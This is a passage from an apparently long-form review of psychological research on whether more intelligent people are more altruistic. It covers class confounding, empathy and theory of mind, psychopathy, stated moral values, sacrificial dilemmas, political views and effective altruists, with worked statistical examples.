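Stark and colleagues think lower-class people help more face to face because they feel more dependent on others. Their evidence is weak. In the survey, they measured dependence by how far people disagreed that "how my life is going depends on me", but people could equally disagree because of bad luck or low confidence. In the experiment, they made people dependent by letting the partner reject the offer, but a selfish player would also share more to avoid rejection.

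### How large a link class could create

If ability and altruism go together only because both depend on class, the correlation between them is

*r*(ability, altruism) = *r*(class, ability) × *r*(class, altruism).

Suppose class correlates with ability at 0.4 and with altruism at 0.065, the figure from Wu and colleagues. Class alone would then produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.065 = 0.026 between ability and altruism, which is small compared with the 0.15 in the Swedish survey or the 0.19 for recorded donations.

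The 0.4 is about right for children. If class follows a bell-shaped distribution and Falk and colleagues' two groups were roughly the upper and lower halves, the IQ gap of 0.65 standard deviations between the groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. Estimates from studies of poverty are lower. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that put the gap in test performance between people with scarce and adequate resources at 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations. The same conversion gives correlations of 0.18 to 0.35.

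But all these calculations use imperfect measures of class, which makes the result too low. Parents' education and income correlated at 0.57 in Falk and colleagues' sample. If each is an equally good but noisy indicator of one underlying thing, only about 57% of the variation in either reflects it. The noise weakens the links between class and both ability and altruism, so the product of the two links has to be divided by 0.57, which raises it from 0.027 to 0.047. People's ratings of their own class match the objective indicators even less well, correlating with them at 0.42 in an American survey that Korndörfer and colleagues used.

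| Basis for the estimate | Class and ability | Class and altruism | Link from class alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed value | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| Studies of poverty | 0.18–0.35 | 0.065 | 0.012–0.023 |
| Children's IQ gap | 0.41 | 0.065 | 0.027 |
| Children's IQ gap, corrected for noise | 0.54 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Children's gaps in IQ and in altruism | 0.41 | 0.13–0.22 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Acts that people reported | 0.40 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
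| Acts that researchers observed | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

The fifth row uses Falk and colleagues' range for altruism and the other preferences instead of the meta-analysis. It gives the largest estimate, but it depends on data from 435 children in two German cities. Across the studies Wu and colleagues collected, children's prosociality had a correlation of only 0.055 with their parents' income and 0.074 with their parents' education.

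To find what would remain of the 0.15 in the Swedish survey among people of equal class, you can use

(0.15 − link from class alone) / (1 − *r*(class, ability)²).

With the assumed values, the slope hardly changes, at 0.124/0.84, or about 0.15. With the highest value in the fifth row's range, it falls to about 0.07. Class could explain anywhere from almost none of the link to about half of it, with more evidence for the lower end.

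The last two rows help in interpreting the earlier experiments. Class is too weakly related to giving in an anonymous dictator game to explain a positive correlation like 0.15. Confounding by class is a more serious worry in surveys, where higher-class people report more good deeds.

### When shortage of money lowers test scores

So far we have treated income as a result of ability. Income could also affect test scores, since people worrying about rent may do worse. They may also give less while money is short. In that case income is both a confounder and a mediator, and a single control for income can't separate the two roles.

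The idea that a lack of money impairs thinking became well known in 2013, when Mani and colleagues tested Indian sugarcane farmers before the harvest, when they had little money, and again afterward. The farmers scored lower before the harvest, by about as much as people do after losing a night's sleep. Later results were mixed. Szecsi and colleagues pooled 14 papers covering about 30,000 people, including only experiments and natural experiments in which people's finances actually changed. People with more money scored 0.06 standard deviations higher, or about one IQ point, and the true figure probably lies between zero and 0.18 standard deviations.

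Szecsi and colleagues summarise the evidence with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. Overall it was 1.35, close to an even balance. It was 8 in favour of an effect in studies that gave people cash with no conditions, but more than 5 against one in studies that compared people before and after payday. So although poor Dutch households returned fewer envelopes the longer it had been since payday, there is little basis for thinking they had become less able to reason.

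One IQ point is far less than the gap of nearly 10 points between the children in Falk and colleagues' study, so short-term money worries are unlikely to create much of the link between ability and altruism. But these experiments tested adults soon after their finances changed, and they can't rule out lasting harm from years of poverty in childhood.

### Ability and trust after a hard childhood

Controlling for class normally assumes that ability has the same effect on everyone. Dawson (2026), in *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, tested this assumption for trust in a survey of 24,140 adults in the United Kingdom. Petrova (2026) describes the measures in *Intelligence makes people more trusting*. Participants took five short tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning with numbers, and said whether most people can be trusted, whether it depends, or whether you can't be too careful. Dawson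 counted a childhood as disadvantaged if at least two of four conditions applied by age 14: living outside a two-parent household, parents without qualifications, parents out of work, and parents in routine jobs.

Dawson found that people with higher cognitive ability were more trusting. According to the University of Bath, where he works, the effect was about half as large among those who had a disadvantaged childhood. This difference remained after he adjusted for people's current circumstances. He also found that the link between maths skills and trust was weaker in poorer countries than in rich ones.

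Suppose the slope is 0.20 for people with an advantaged childhood and 0.10 for the rest, who make up a quarter of the population. The average slope is 0.175, which is wrong for both groups. An ordinary control for class allows disadvantaged people to be less trusting overall but still gives them the same slope as everyone else, so it doesn't fix this. A sample of mostly middle-class students would make the link look stronger than it is in the whole population.

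Dawson's explanation is that able children in stable surroundings learn the benefits of trusting people, while those in harsher places have fewer chances to do so. *Family background and peer victimization are associated with generalized trust* fits this account, since differences in trust between family classes were minimal at age 13 and widened through adolescence. An intelligent person who has met many dishonest people may also be right to say that you can't be too careful.

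Trust is a belief about how others behave, and a selfish person can hold it too. Trust could still affect giving, because someone who expects a charity to waste money has less reason to donate. *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* cites research in which people who trusted others more also volunteered more often. Dawson did not measure giving or concern for others, so we don't know whether a hard childhood also weakens the link between ability and altruism.

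### Elites chosen for their ability

Researchers can also study very able people at selective institutions, but these institutions don't choose people for ability alone. In 2015 Fisman and colleagues reported that students at Yale Law School were more selfish in dictator games than a broad sample of Americans, and cared more about the total paid out than about equal shares. These students had very high test scores, but they had also chosen law, competed hard for a place and, in many cases, grown up wealthy.

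Selection of this kind can make ability appear to reduce giving when it has no effect. Suppose a school admits the top 1% of applicants on the sum of ability and ambition, weighted equally, and that the two are unrelated among applicants. Those admitted will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average in each. If ability has no effect on giving and each standard deviation of ambition reduces it by 0.2 standard deviations, the admitted students will give almost 0.4 standard deviations less than other applicants.

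In the supplement to *Social Class and Prosociality*, Wu and colleagues report that income, education, occupation and self-rated class were each associated with greater prosociality among non-student adults, but none clearly was among students. A student's own income is a poor measure of the resources available to them, and most of their classmates have reached a similar level of education. To learn about ability from an elite school, researchers would need to compare its students with applicants who were equally ambitious and came from similar families but scored lower.

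## Whether understanding other people brings caring about them

Family background and social class probably explain only part of the link between intelligence and altruism. Intelligence may also increase altruism by improving empathy. More intelligent people may work out sooner what others need, come to feel for them, and so help more.

### The path through empathy

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, tested this idea with 518 undergraduates, who took Raven's matrices and filled in three questionnaires. These covered help they had given to relatives, friends and strangers; several kinds of empathy; and moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Students with higher matrix scores reported more helping. Their self-ratings of perspective-taking, concern for people in need, and moral identity could statistically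 account for this link in both men and women.

This kind of mediation analysis uses the same sum as the earlier example with income. In a later study of 759 students, Guo and colleagues found that ability predicted empathy with a slope of 0.30, in standard deviations. Among students of equal ability, empathy predicted helping with a slope of 0.28, and among students with equal empathy, ability predicted helping with a slope of 0.20. The total is

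0.20 + 0.30 × 0.28 ≈ 0.28,

which matches the observed 0.29 apart from rounding. About 29% of the link therefore runs through empathy, if empathy really does come between ability and helping.

The calculation can't show that empathy leads to helping, because it assumes that it does. Able students may instead help more for some other reason, and people who help may come to think of themselves as empathetic. In that case, the same three correlations imply that about 27% of the link between ability and empathy runs through helping. Both versions fit the data perfectly, and the students reported their empathy and their helping at the same time, so their answers can't show which came first.

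A common cause could also produce the pattern. Hur (2020), in *Relationships between cognitive abilities and prosocial behavior are entirely explained by shared genetic influences*, drew that conclusion from Nigerian twins. (Genes would also appear to explain the link if they affected ability and ability then affected helping, so this doesn't rule out a path through empathy.)

A more ordinary problem is that people may describe themselves too favourably. If this tendency correlates at 0.4 with both the empathy and the helping questionnaires, but not with ability, the share that runs through empathy falls from 29% to about 13%. Moral identity is even more vulnerable to this bias, because a student who says that being kind matters to her self-image will probably also say that she is kind.

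The link in the later study also depended on mindfulness, meaning how attentively students said they lived in the present. Among less mindful students, those with higher ability reported more empathy and more helping. Among more mindful students, ability had no clear link with empathy, and those with higher ability reported slightly less helping. Guo and colleagues suggest that calm acceptance of the present keeps able people from acting on others' distress. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because helping scores averaged 83 out of 105 and students who rated themselves highly on everything had little room to score higher. That could weaken the link between ability and helping, but it couldn't reverse it.

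To establish which comes first, researchers would need to measure ability, empathy and helping at different times, or increase people's empathy and see whether they then help more. It would also be useful to test how well people understand others instead of asking them to rate themselves.

### Reading eyes

The best-known test of this kind is Reading the Mind in the Eyes. People look at photographs that show only a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. It tests cognitive empathy because it tests theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's mental states.

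The psychologists who developed the eyes test found no significant correlation with intelligence and suggested that it measured something separate. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) pooled 77 results from 3,583 people and found a correlation of 0.24. With a correlation of that size, about 58% of people above the median in intelligence would also be above the median on the eyes test. Selective publication is unlikely to explain the result, because most of the 77 correlations had gone unreported until researchers supplied them on request.

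In *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, Murphy and Hall (2011) had earlier found a correlation of 0.19 between the two across 38 samples. They analyzed other tests, in which people judge emotions, intentions or thoughts from faces, voices and movements, so the link doesn't depend on one set of photographs.

Some of the link between intelligence and eyes scores may reflect vocabulary, since a person who doesn't know the four words can't choose well between them. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, tested 42 students and found that verbal IQ helped explain their scores but skill at recognising faces did not. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found that a short version of the test was strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately to cognitive empathy.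 But vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation, because non-verbal ability predicted eyes scores as well as verbal ability did in Baker and colleagues' much larger sample.

A person can read others well without being any kinder. In *Enhancing the Prediction of Emotionally Intelligent Behavior*, verbal reasoning correlated at 0.35 with scores on the eyes test and also with tested emotional intelligence (skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions). Agreeableness did not correlate significantly with either.

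### Whether skilled readers help more

*Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence* (Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer, 2023) compared tested and self-rated emotional ability, using data from 299 of 331 Croatian students. In one test, the students said which simple emotions are always part of a complex emotion and which never are. In the other, they judged how useful various actions would be to someone in an emotional situation, and the researchers scored their answers against experts' judgements. The students also rated their own emotional skills, their empathy, and how often they had helped others at some sacrifice to themselves.

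Reported helping was related to self-rated emotional skill, with a slope of 0.39, but not to either test score. Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer conclude that people's perception of their emotional abilities matters for helping, rather than the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that self-rated skill and reported helping may correlate partly because both are self-ratings. With 299 students, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.11 in either direction, so a weak link between tested skill and helping remains possible.

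Students who did better on the two tests didn't rate their own cognitive empathy higher. This is a problem for the theory that cognitive ability leads to helping through perspective-taking, because the Chinese students only rated their own perspective-taking, and their ratings may have measured how perceptive they thought they were.

Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer propose measuring actual generosity with a dictator game. Lang, DeAngelo and Bongard (2018) had already done so in *Theory of Mind and General Intelligence in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, which also used the eyes test and the Wonderlic ability test. They analysed the choices of 70 dictators and 70 people who made offers in an ultimatum game, each dividing $10. The averages below combine the scores they report for each amount.

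| | People | Average eyes score | Average Wonderlic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators who gave $3 or less | 32 | 26.2 | 35.8 |
| Dictators who gave $4 or more | 38 | 28.6 | 34.9 |
| Ultimatum offers of $3 or less | 22 | 27.1 | 37.6 |
| Ultimatum offers of $4 or more | 48 | 26.9 | 33.8 |

In the dictator game, people who gave more were better at judging mental states from the eyes but were no more intelligent. When Lang and colleagues put the eyes score and the Wonderlic intelligence score in one model, only the eyes score predicted giving. In the ultimatum game, the eyes score did not clearly predict offers. More intelligent people offered less, though this link weakened once the researchers accounted for university, field of study and eyes score.

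Making a lower offer sometimes reduced the proposer's earnings. Recipients accepted every $4 offer, which left the proposer with $6, but they refused nearly half of the $3 offers, so proposers who offered $3 earned only $3.77 on average. These proposers had higher Wonderlic scores than those who offered $4. In Osaka, however, higher-ability players tended to make slightly higher ultimatum offers, so neither result reliably shows how intelligent people bargain.

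The dictators' results are consistent with ability having a small effect on giving through understanding. The difference in eyes scores between the more and less generous dictators corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. If ability improves eye reading (a correlation of 0.24) and eye reading increases giving (0.36), ability will correlate with giving at about 0.09. A sample of 70 is far too small to detect that. Alternatively, skill at reading eyes may not make anyone generous, and people who already care about others may become better at it because they pay more attention to faces.

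### Three-year-olds in Zambia

Young children can't fill in questionnaires, and they have had less time to learn to protect a reputation. Chernyak, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Varieties of Young Children's Prosocial Behavior in Zambia*, tested 377 three-year-olds in rural villages. The children did four short tasks and took a standard test of early cognitive ability, which covered skills such as memory and recognising patterns.

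In the helping task, an adult seemed to drop some sticks by accident. She said "Oops" and waited ten seconds. If the child did nothing, she gave three more hints, ending with a direct request for help with her hands held out. In the comforting task, the adult's favourite toy broke, and the child could hand her another one or try to mend it. In one giving task, the child had a single attractive toy and could keep it or give it to a doll that was "very sad". In the other, which required a smaller sacrifice, the child had three toys to divide with another sad doll.

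About three-quarters or more of the children helped and comforted, but far fewer gave toys away. The table shows the researchers' estimates as the change in the odds for a child one standard deviation higher in ability.

| Task | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Helped with the sticks | 69% higher |
| Comforted the adult | 52% higher |
| Gave away the only toy | 31% higher |
| Gave away at least one of three toys | No clear change |

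If an average child had a 78% chance of helping with the sticks, a child one standard deviation higher in ability would have about an 86% chance.

More able children may have wanted to help more, or they may have been quicker to see what the adult needed. Suppose every child who notices the problem has a 90% chance of acting on it. If 80% of less able children and 90% of more able children notice, then 72% of the less able and 81% of the more able will help, even though both groups care equally. The hints make the two explanations hard to separate, because responding to the last one requires understanding a spoken request. Chernyak and colleagues also left out the control conditions that earlier studies had used. Without a condition in which the adult doesn't need the sticks, a child who likes picking things up looks the same as one who wants to help.

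The gift of the only toy is the best evidence of concern, because giving it meant a real loss. The child also had less to work out, since the adult said that the doll was sad and that the toy would make it feel better. But the evidence for the link with ability is weak (*p* = 0.029, in one of four tasks), and ability didn't predict whether children shared one of three toys. Children who gave away their only toy were also no more likely to help or comfort the adult. The task still required some understanding, because a child had to grasp the pretence that a doll can be sad. The researchers suspect that unfamiliarity with pretend play reduced giving, since children whose parents had looked at books with them were more likely to share one of the three toys.

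### Psychopathy

If understanding others reliably led to caring about them, hardly anyone would read others well and feel nothing for them. Psychopathy is the obvious place to look for such people. Psychologists use the term for a cluster of traits that people have to varying degrees, including callousness, lack of remorse, deceit, manipulation and impulsiveness. Hervey Cleckley's 1941 book, which gave one of the earliest clinical descriptions, listed "good intelligence" among the typical features, and fictional villains such as Hannibal Lecter have helped that idea persist.

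*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies of 46,784 people, including prisoners, patients, students and children. Psychopathy correlated with intelligence at −0.07 overall, so more psychopathic people are, if anything, slightly less intelligent. The correlation differed between four groups of psychopathic traits.

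| Traits | Full IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal: charm, grandiosity, manipulation | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Affective: callousness, lack of remorse | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Lifestyle: impulsiveness, need for stimulation | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Antisocial: early behaviour problems, crime | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

More intelligent people seem to be a little more charming and manipulative but less callous. Researchers often combine these interpersonal and affective traits into one score, and that score had almost no link with intelligence (0.01), presumably because the opposite links cancel out.

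The figure for manipulation is doubtful. A full IQ score combines verbal and non-verbal ability, so it shouldn't correlate at 0.14 with a trait that is almost unrelated to either. The mismatch probably arises because the three columns come from different small sets of studies. The results for callousness are more consistent, with a clear negative correlation in all three columns.

This is some of the better evidence that ability is connected with concern itself, because many of the studies used a trained assessor's checklist rather than the person's own rating. But articulate prisoners may be better at sounding sorry, which would make intelligent people look less callous than they are. Selection into prison also matters, because the samples miss callous people who are clever enough to avoid conviction, though they also miss most clever people who aren't callous.

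Cognitive ability therefore predicts skill at reading other people, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.24 on tests. Its link with concern for them is weaker and less certain. The best estimate is a correlation of 0.16 with lower callousness, but someone who isn't callous may not be especially generous. More intelligent students also rate their own concern more highly, but no test confirms those ratings, and agreeableness is unrelated to skill at reading people.

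A correlation of −0.16 is weak enough that many people could have high ability and little concern for others. If both traits follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 3.4% of people with an IQ of 115 would be among the most callous 5% of the population, as would about 2.3% of those with an IQ of 130.

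## Comparing the values that people state

Researchers also ask people directly how much they value helping others, fairness or tradition. Two recent studies seem to conflict on whether more intelligent people place more or less value on caring for others.

In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (2024), Anglim and Marty analysed the answers of 15,552 Australian adults who took ability tests and filled in a values questionnaire while applying for jobs. The 57-item questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts what people find important into ten broad values. Two of these, benevolence and universalism, are mainly about other people. Benevolence means helping, especially people close to you, and universalism covers tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare. More intelligent applicants put more weight on benevolence, universalism and self-direction (thinking and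 choosing for oneself), and less on security, tradition and conformity. All of these links were weak, as Hedrih notes in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (2024).

*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) found that more intelligent people endorsed every moral value in its questionnaire less strongly, including care. The study used the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed with data from 25 populations. It measures six kinds of moral concern, or "foundations". Psychologists call care and equality "individualizing" because they protect individual people. The other four are proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The study calls these "binding" because they help hold a group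 together.

*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies. In the first, 802 people filled in the questionnaire, and 463 of them came back about two weeks later for tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second, 857 other people did both in one session, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows the links with general intelligence.

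| | First study (463 people) | Second study (857 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Individualizing foundations | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Binding foundations | −0.24 | −0.25 |

If we read −0.19 as a correlation, about 44% of people above the median in intelligence would be above the median in care and equality. The figures come from statistical models that allow for measurement error, so the correlations between the raw scores are probably weaker. But two samples gave almost the same results, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

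Zakharin and Bates interpret this as "morality suppression", in which analytical thinking weakens intuitive moral reactions of every kind. Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, instead expected people who seldom question their intuitions to endorse the binding foundations more, but not the individualizing ones.

### Rating values and ranking them

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire usually subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. The adjusted score shows how important benevolence is to a person compared with their other values. Researchers don't normally make this adjustment to scores on moral foundations.

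The adjustment can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose Ana and Ben rate four values from 1 to 6.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 4 | 5 |
| Independence | 3 | 4 |
| Security | 2 | 6 |
| Tradition | 1 | 6 |
| Own average | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| Helping others, minus own average | +1.5 | −0.25 |

Ben rates helping others higher than Ana does, but Ana ranks it first among her values and Ben ranks it behind security and tradition. If Ana is the more intelligent of the two, intelligent people would seem to value helping less by the plain ratings but more by the adjusted scores.

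Adjusted scores also can't all fall as ability rises. If *x*ₖ is a person's rating of value *k* and *m* is their average across *K* values, then

(*x*₁ − *m*) + (*x*₂ − *m*) + … + (*x*ₖ − *m*) = 0, summing over all *K* values.

Under this scoring, if more intelligent people score lower on some values, they must score higher on others. In the Australian results, the more intelligent applicants scored higher on three values and lower on three. The scoring would produce such a mix even if they cared less about everything.

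We can roughly apply the same adjustment to the British results. In the first study, the average link across the six foundations was about (2 × −0.19 + 4 × −0.24)/6 = −0.22, so the individualizing foundations were 0.03 above the average. In the second study, they were about 0.05 above it. These estimates assume that the foundations within each group have the same link with intelligence and that people's scores vary about equally on all six. Compared with their other moral values, more intelligent people in Britain also put slightly more weight on care and equality. The British results and the earlier ones may reflect the same priorities and differ mainly in how researchers scored the answers.

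The adjusted score is better if Ben just likes high numbers, but if he really does care more than Ana about everything, the adjustment removes a real difference between them. Neither score measures how much either of them would sacrifice for a stranger. For that we would need to compare how much they value helping with how much they value their own comfort or money, and none of the six moral foundations covers self-interest.

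### Other reasons for the disagreement

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and survey researchers find this more often among people with less education. On the moral foundations questionnaire, agreeing always raises a person's score, so this habit could make less intelligent people look more moral.

The habit probably explains only part of the link. If it correlates at −0.3 with intelligence, it would need to correlate at 0.19/0.3 = 0.63 with the scores for care and equality to produce the whole link of −0.19 by itself. It would then account for 40% of the variation in those scores. Researchers could check by adding reversed statements, such as "people make too much fuss about the suffering of others". Someone who agrees with both this and its opposite is probably agreeing out of habit.

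Careless answers are a less promising explanation. A person who ticks boxes at random will do badly on the ability tests and, on average, rate care near the middle of the scale. Most people rate it well above that, so careless participants would make less intelligent people look *less* caring.

The Australians also had more reason to give flattering answers than people in an ordinary research survey, because they were applying for jobs. More intelligent applicants may have been better at guessing which answers an employer would like, probably including benevolent ones, which could have created or exaggerated the positive link in Australia. It is harder to see why applicants who wanted to please an employer would play down conformity.

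The questionnaires also define concern for others differently. The equality foundation is largely about equal outcomes, such as everyone having roughly the same income. Someone who thinks equal pay would make everybody poorer will score low on it, but may score high on universalism by valuing tolerance and the welfare of people everywhere. This difference can't explain why the British participants with higher ability also endorsed care less.

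Hedrih reports that the link with benevolence and universalism in Australia came entirely from verbal ability, which depends heavily on what a person has learned. Abstract reasoning was related only to security and tradition, which better reasoners valued less. If reasoning by itself led people to care more about others, abstract reasoning should also have predicted benevolence or universalism. Education, reading or skill at interpreting the questions would explain these results better.

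### Agreeableness and compassion

On personality questionnaires, people describe what they are like rather than what they value. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled 272 samples with 162,636 people. Agreeableness correlated at 0.00 with intelligence, and the true average is probably within 0.02 of zero. Women rated themselves as more agreeable than men did, and men scored slightly higher on the intelligence tests, but adjusting for sex raised the correlation by only about 0.02.

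Intelligence could be positively linked to some parts of agreeableness and negatively linked to others, even if the average link is zero, as is the case with psychopathic traits. The table shows the narrower scales closest to altruism from four widely used questionnaires.

| Scale | Questionnaire | People | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | NEO | 28,635 | −0.07 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | 28,635 | −0.05 |
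| Altruism | HEXACO | 29,659 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory–2 | 1,477 | 0.01 |
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | 3,044 | 0.10 |

The highest correlation, 0.10, comes from a fairly small sample, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18. The average correlation across the two altruism and two compassion scales, weighted by sample size, is about −0.03. The scales differ enough that a researcher who used only one of them could report a positive link, a negative link or none.

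Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, found a much higher correlation of 0.21 between general ability and compassion, based on 17 samples with 357,568 people. In the same collection, however, compassion correlated at −0.05 with fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 42 samples with 41,967 people. Stanek and Ones weight each sample by its size, so one very large survey can largely determine an average. Their largest sample was Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960, and *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023) reports that some links were weaker without it. The 0.21 may therefore mostly describe American teenagers from that time. The similar traits of tender-mindedness (−0.04) and nurturance (0.02) had almost no link with general ability.

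These results don't fit well with the Swedish survey, in which more intelligent men rated themselves as more altruistic. One possible reason is that people judge their own kindness against that of the people they know. If intelligent people have friends who donate and volunteer a lot, they may give more than average and still call themselves only moderately generous. Answers to questions about specific acts or sums of money should depend less on such comparisons.

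### Sacrificing one person to save several

Some philosophers who expect reasoning to lead to impartial concern are consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best results overall. Psychologists usually test for consequentialist judgement with dilemmas in which you can save several people by killing or harming one. A consequentialist would normally choose to do so. Under the opposing view, deontology, some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would lead to a better result.

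According to a popular theory, people reject the sacrifice because of a fast emotional reaction against doing harm, and accept it when slower reasoning prevails. If so, more intelligent people might accept it more often. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested this in three studies with 675 people. Two groups of Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve up to 45 logic problems, and a group of North Americans recruited online took a ten-word vocabulary test. Overall, the correlation between intelligence and consequentialist judgement was −0.02. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one, although results varied more between the three studies than chance would usually produce.

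Patil and colleagues reported the opposite in 2021, that people with better reasoning ability were more likely to choose the consequentialist option. Earlier studies using the cognitive reflection test were also inconsistent. Those that Bostyn and colleagues cite found correlations from 0.00 to 0.39, the highest in a sample of only 41 people. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that such links come from the motivation to think hard, which the test partly measures, and not from ability. Motivated people may take longer to answer, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade.

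A person might also accept the sacrifice because harming people doesn't bother them. In their second study, Bostyn and colleagues separated this from a concern for results by using two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, the harm prevents something much worse, such as torturing someone to stop a bomb. In the other, it doesn't, such as torturing someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop. Let *U* be the probability that a person decides by the results and *D* the probability that, if they don't, they reject the harm on principle. Then

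P(reject, bus stop) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

P(reject, bomb) = (1 − *U*)*D*.

*U* is the rate at which someone rejects torture in cases like the bus stop minus the rate in cases like the bomb. Someone indifferent to harm accepts torture in both and so gets a *U* of zero, despite giving the "consequentialist" answer about the bomb. The Belgian students averaged 0.47 for *U* and 0.71 for *D*, so a typical student would reject torture in about 85% of cases like the bus stop and 38% of cases like the bomb.

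Even this improved measure is weak evidence about altruism, because people give up nothing whichever answer they choose, and concern for others can lead to either answer. In studies that Bostyn and colleagues cite, people who felt more concern for those in need were more likely to reject the sacrifice, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.30. They seem to have rejected it because they disliked the act of harming someone, not because they cared more about that particular victim.

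Consequentialism can also require people to make sacrifices themselves, for example by giving money to strangers who need it more. Psychologists call support for this idea impartial beneficence, and it is much closer to altruism than a willingness to sacrifice somebody else. Bostyn and colleagues didn't measure impartial beneficence, and they accept that it might be related to intelligence.

### Political views

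Support for redistribution might seem to show concern for poorer people. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, asked Swedish men how much the state should even out incomes, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (everyone ends up with the same income). They matched the answers of 271 men, aged 33 to 61, with military test scores and tax records. Only 36% of the men they contacted replied.

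Men one standard deviation higher in ability wanted 6.7 points less redistribution, or 5.0 points less after accounting for age, early schooling and childhood class. The adjusted difference is as large as the one associated with an extra $35,000 of income a year. But men with higher ability also said they were more willing to give to charity. This link is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, close to the figure from the larger Swedish survey of altruism.

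Income explains part of more able men's greater opposition to redistribution. Men one standard deviation higher in ability earned about 42,700 kronor (roughly $7,000) more a year, and each extra 10,000 kronor was associated with about 0.18 points less support among men of equal ability. Income therefore explains about 0.8 points of the 5-point difference. More able men were also more inclined to think that economic success depends on effort and not luck, and this belief explains a similar amount. Together, income and beliefs about success account for about a quarter of the link between ability and opposition to redistribution.

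It is therefore risky to infer how much people care about others from the policies they support. By the earlier condition for helping, α*B* > *c*, you support a policy if the total benefit you think it will bring other people, *B*, multiplied by the weight you put on their welfare, α, is greater than its cost to you, *c*. Suppose a new tax costs you €100 and your α is 0.3. If you think other people will gain €500, the tax is worth 0.3 × 500 = €150 to you, and you support it. If you think it will discourage work and leave them only €100 better off, it is worth €30, and you oppose it. A completely selfish person who expects to receive money from the tax will also support it. In the Swedish sample, men who were more willing to give to charity were not clearly more or less in favour of redistribution.

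Across studies from different countries, more intelligent people lean only slightly towards economic conservatism. A meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.07.

More intelligent people tend to be less conservative on social questions, but this seems to depend on education. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, describes research by Isen and colleagues on families in Minnesota. Among 3,291 middle-aged parents, the more intelligent were much less traditional if they had been to college, but the link was fairly weak among those who had left education after high school. The researchers also followed 2,769 of these families' children from age 17 to 29. At 17, the children's views were not linked to their intelligence. Those who went to college then became less traditional, especially the more intelligent, while those who didn't became slightly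 more traditional regardless of intelligence.

The questionnaire covered obscenity, religious authority and strict parenting, so the answers could change a lot without any change in concern for other people. Someone can stop believing in strict discipline without becoming more generous, and a devout traditionalist may give away a tenth of her income.

College may not have caused the change, because people who choose college differ from those who don't, and people who skip it often marry and have children earlier. If college did cause it, intelligent students may have absorbed more of what their professors taught, or noticed sooner which opinions carry prestige. In both cases, ability would help people adopt the values around them, whatever those values are, so the most intelligent students at a college that taught respect for tradition might become the most traditional.

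## Whether the concern reaches strangers, outsiders and animals

People who value kindness may still keep most of it for their friends and family. Someone could share fairly with a fellow student in a dictator game and give no thought to foreigners, despised minorities or farm animals. Researchers have studied unusually impartial altruists, prejudice against other groups, and people who give up meat to find out whether more intelligent people extend their concern more widely.

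### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of people who make large sacrifices for strangers. One was 119 effective altruists, who belong to a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, often by donating to distant people in great need. The other was 65 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The researchers compared both with 176 controls of similar age, sex and nationality from a site that pays people to take surveys. On average, effective altruists said they gave away 15.6% of their income, kidney donors 10.5% and controls 3.7%. Both groups of altruists also reported volunteering more than twice as much as the controls.

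Everyone did the cognitive reflection puzzles, a set of harder problems about common biases in judgement, and questionnaires on how they think and feel. The table shows how the altruists differed from the controls.

| | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection puzzles | Higher | Lower |
| Harder problems about biases | Higher | Higher |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | Higher | No clear difference |
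| Willingness to change one's mind | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Concern for people in need | No clear difference | Higher |
| Awareness of own emotions | No clear difference | Higher |
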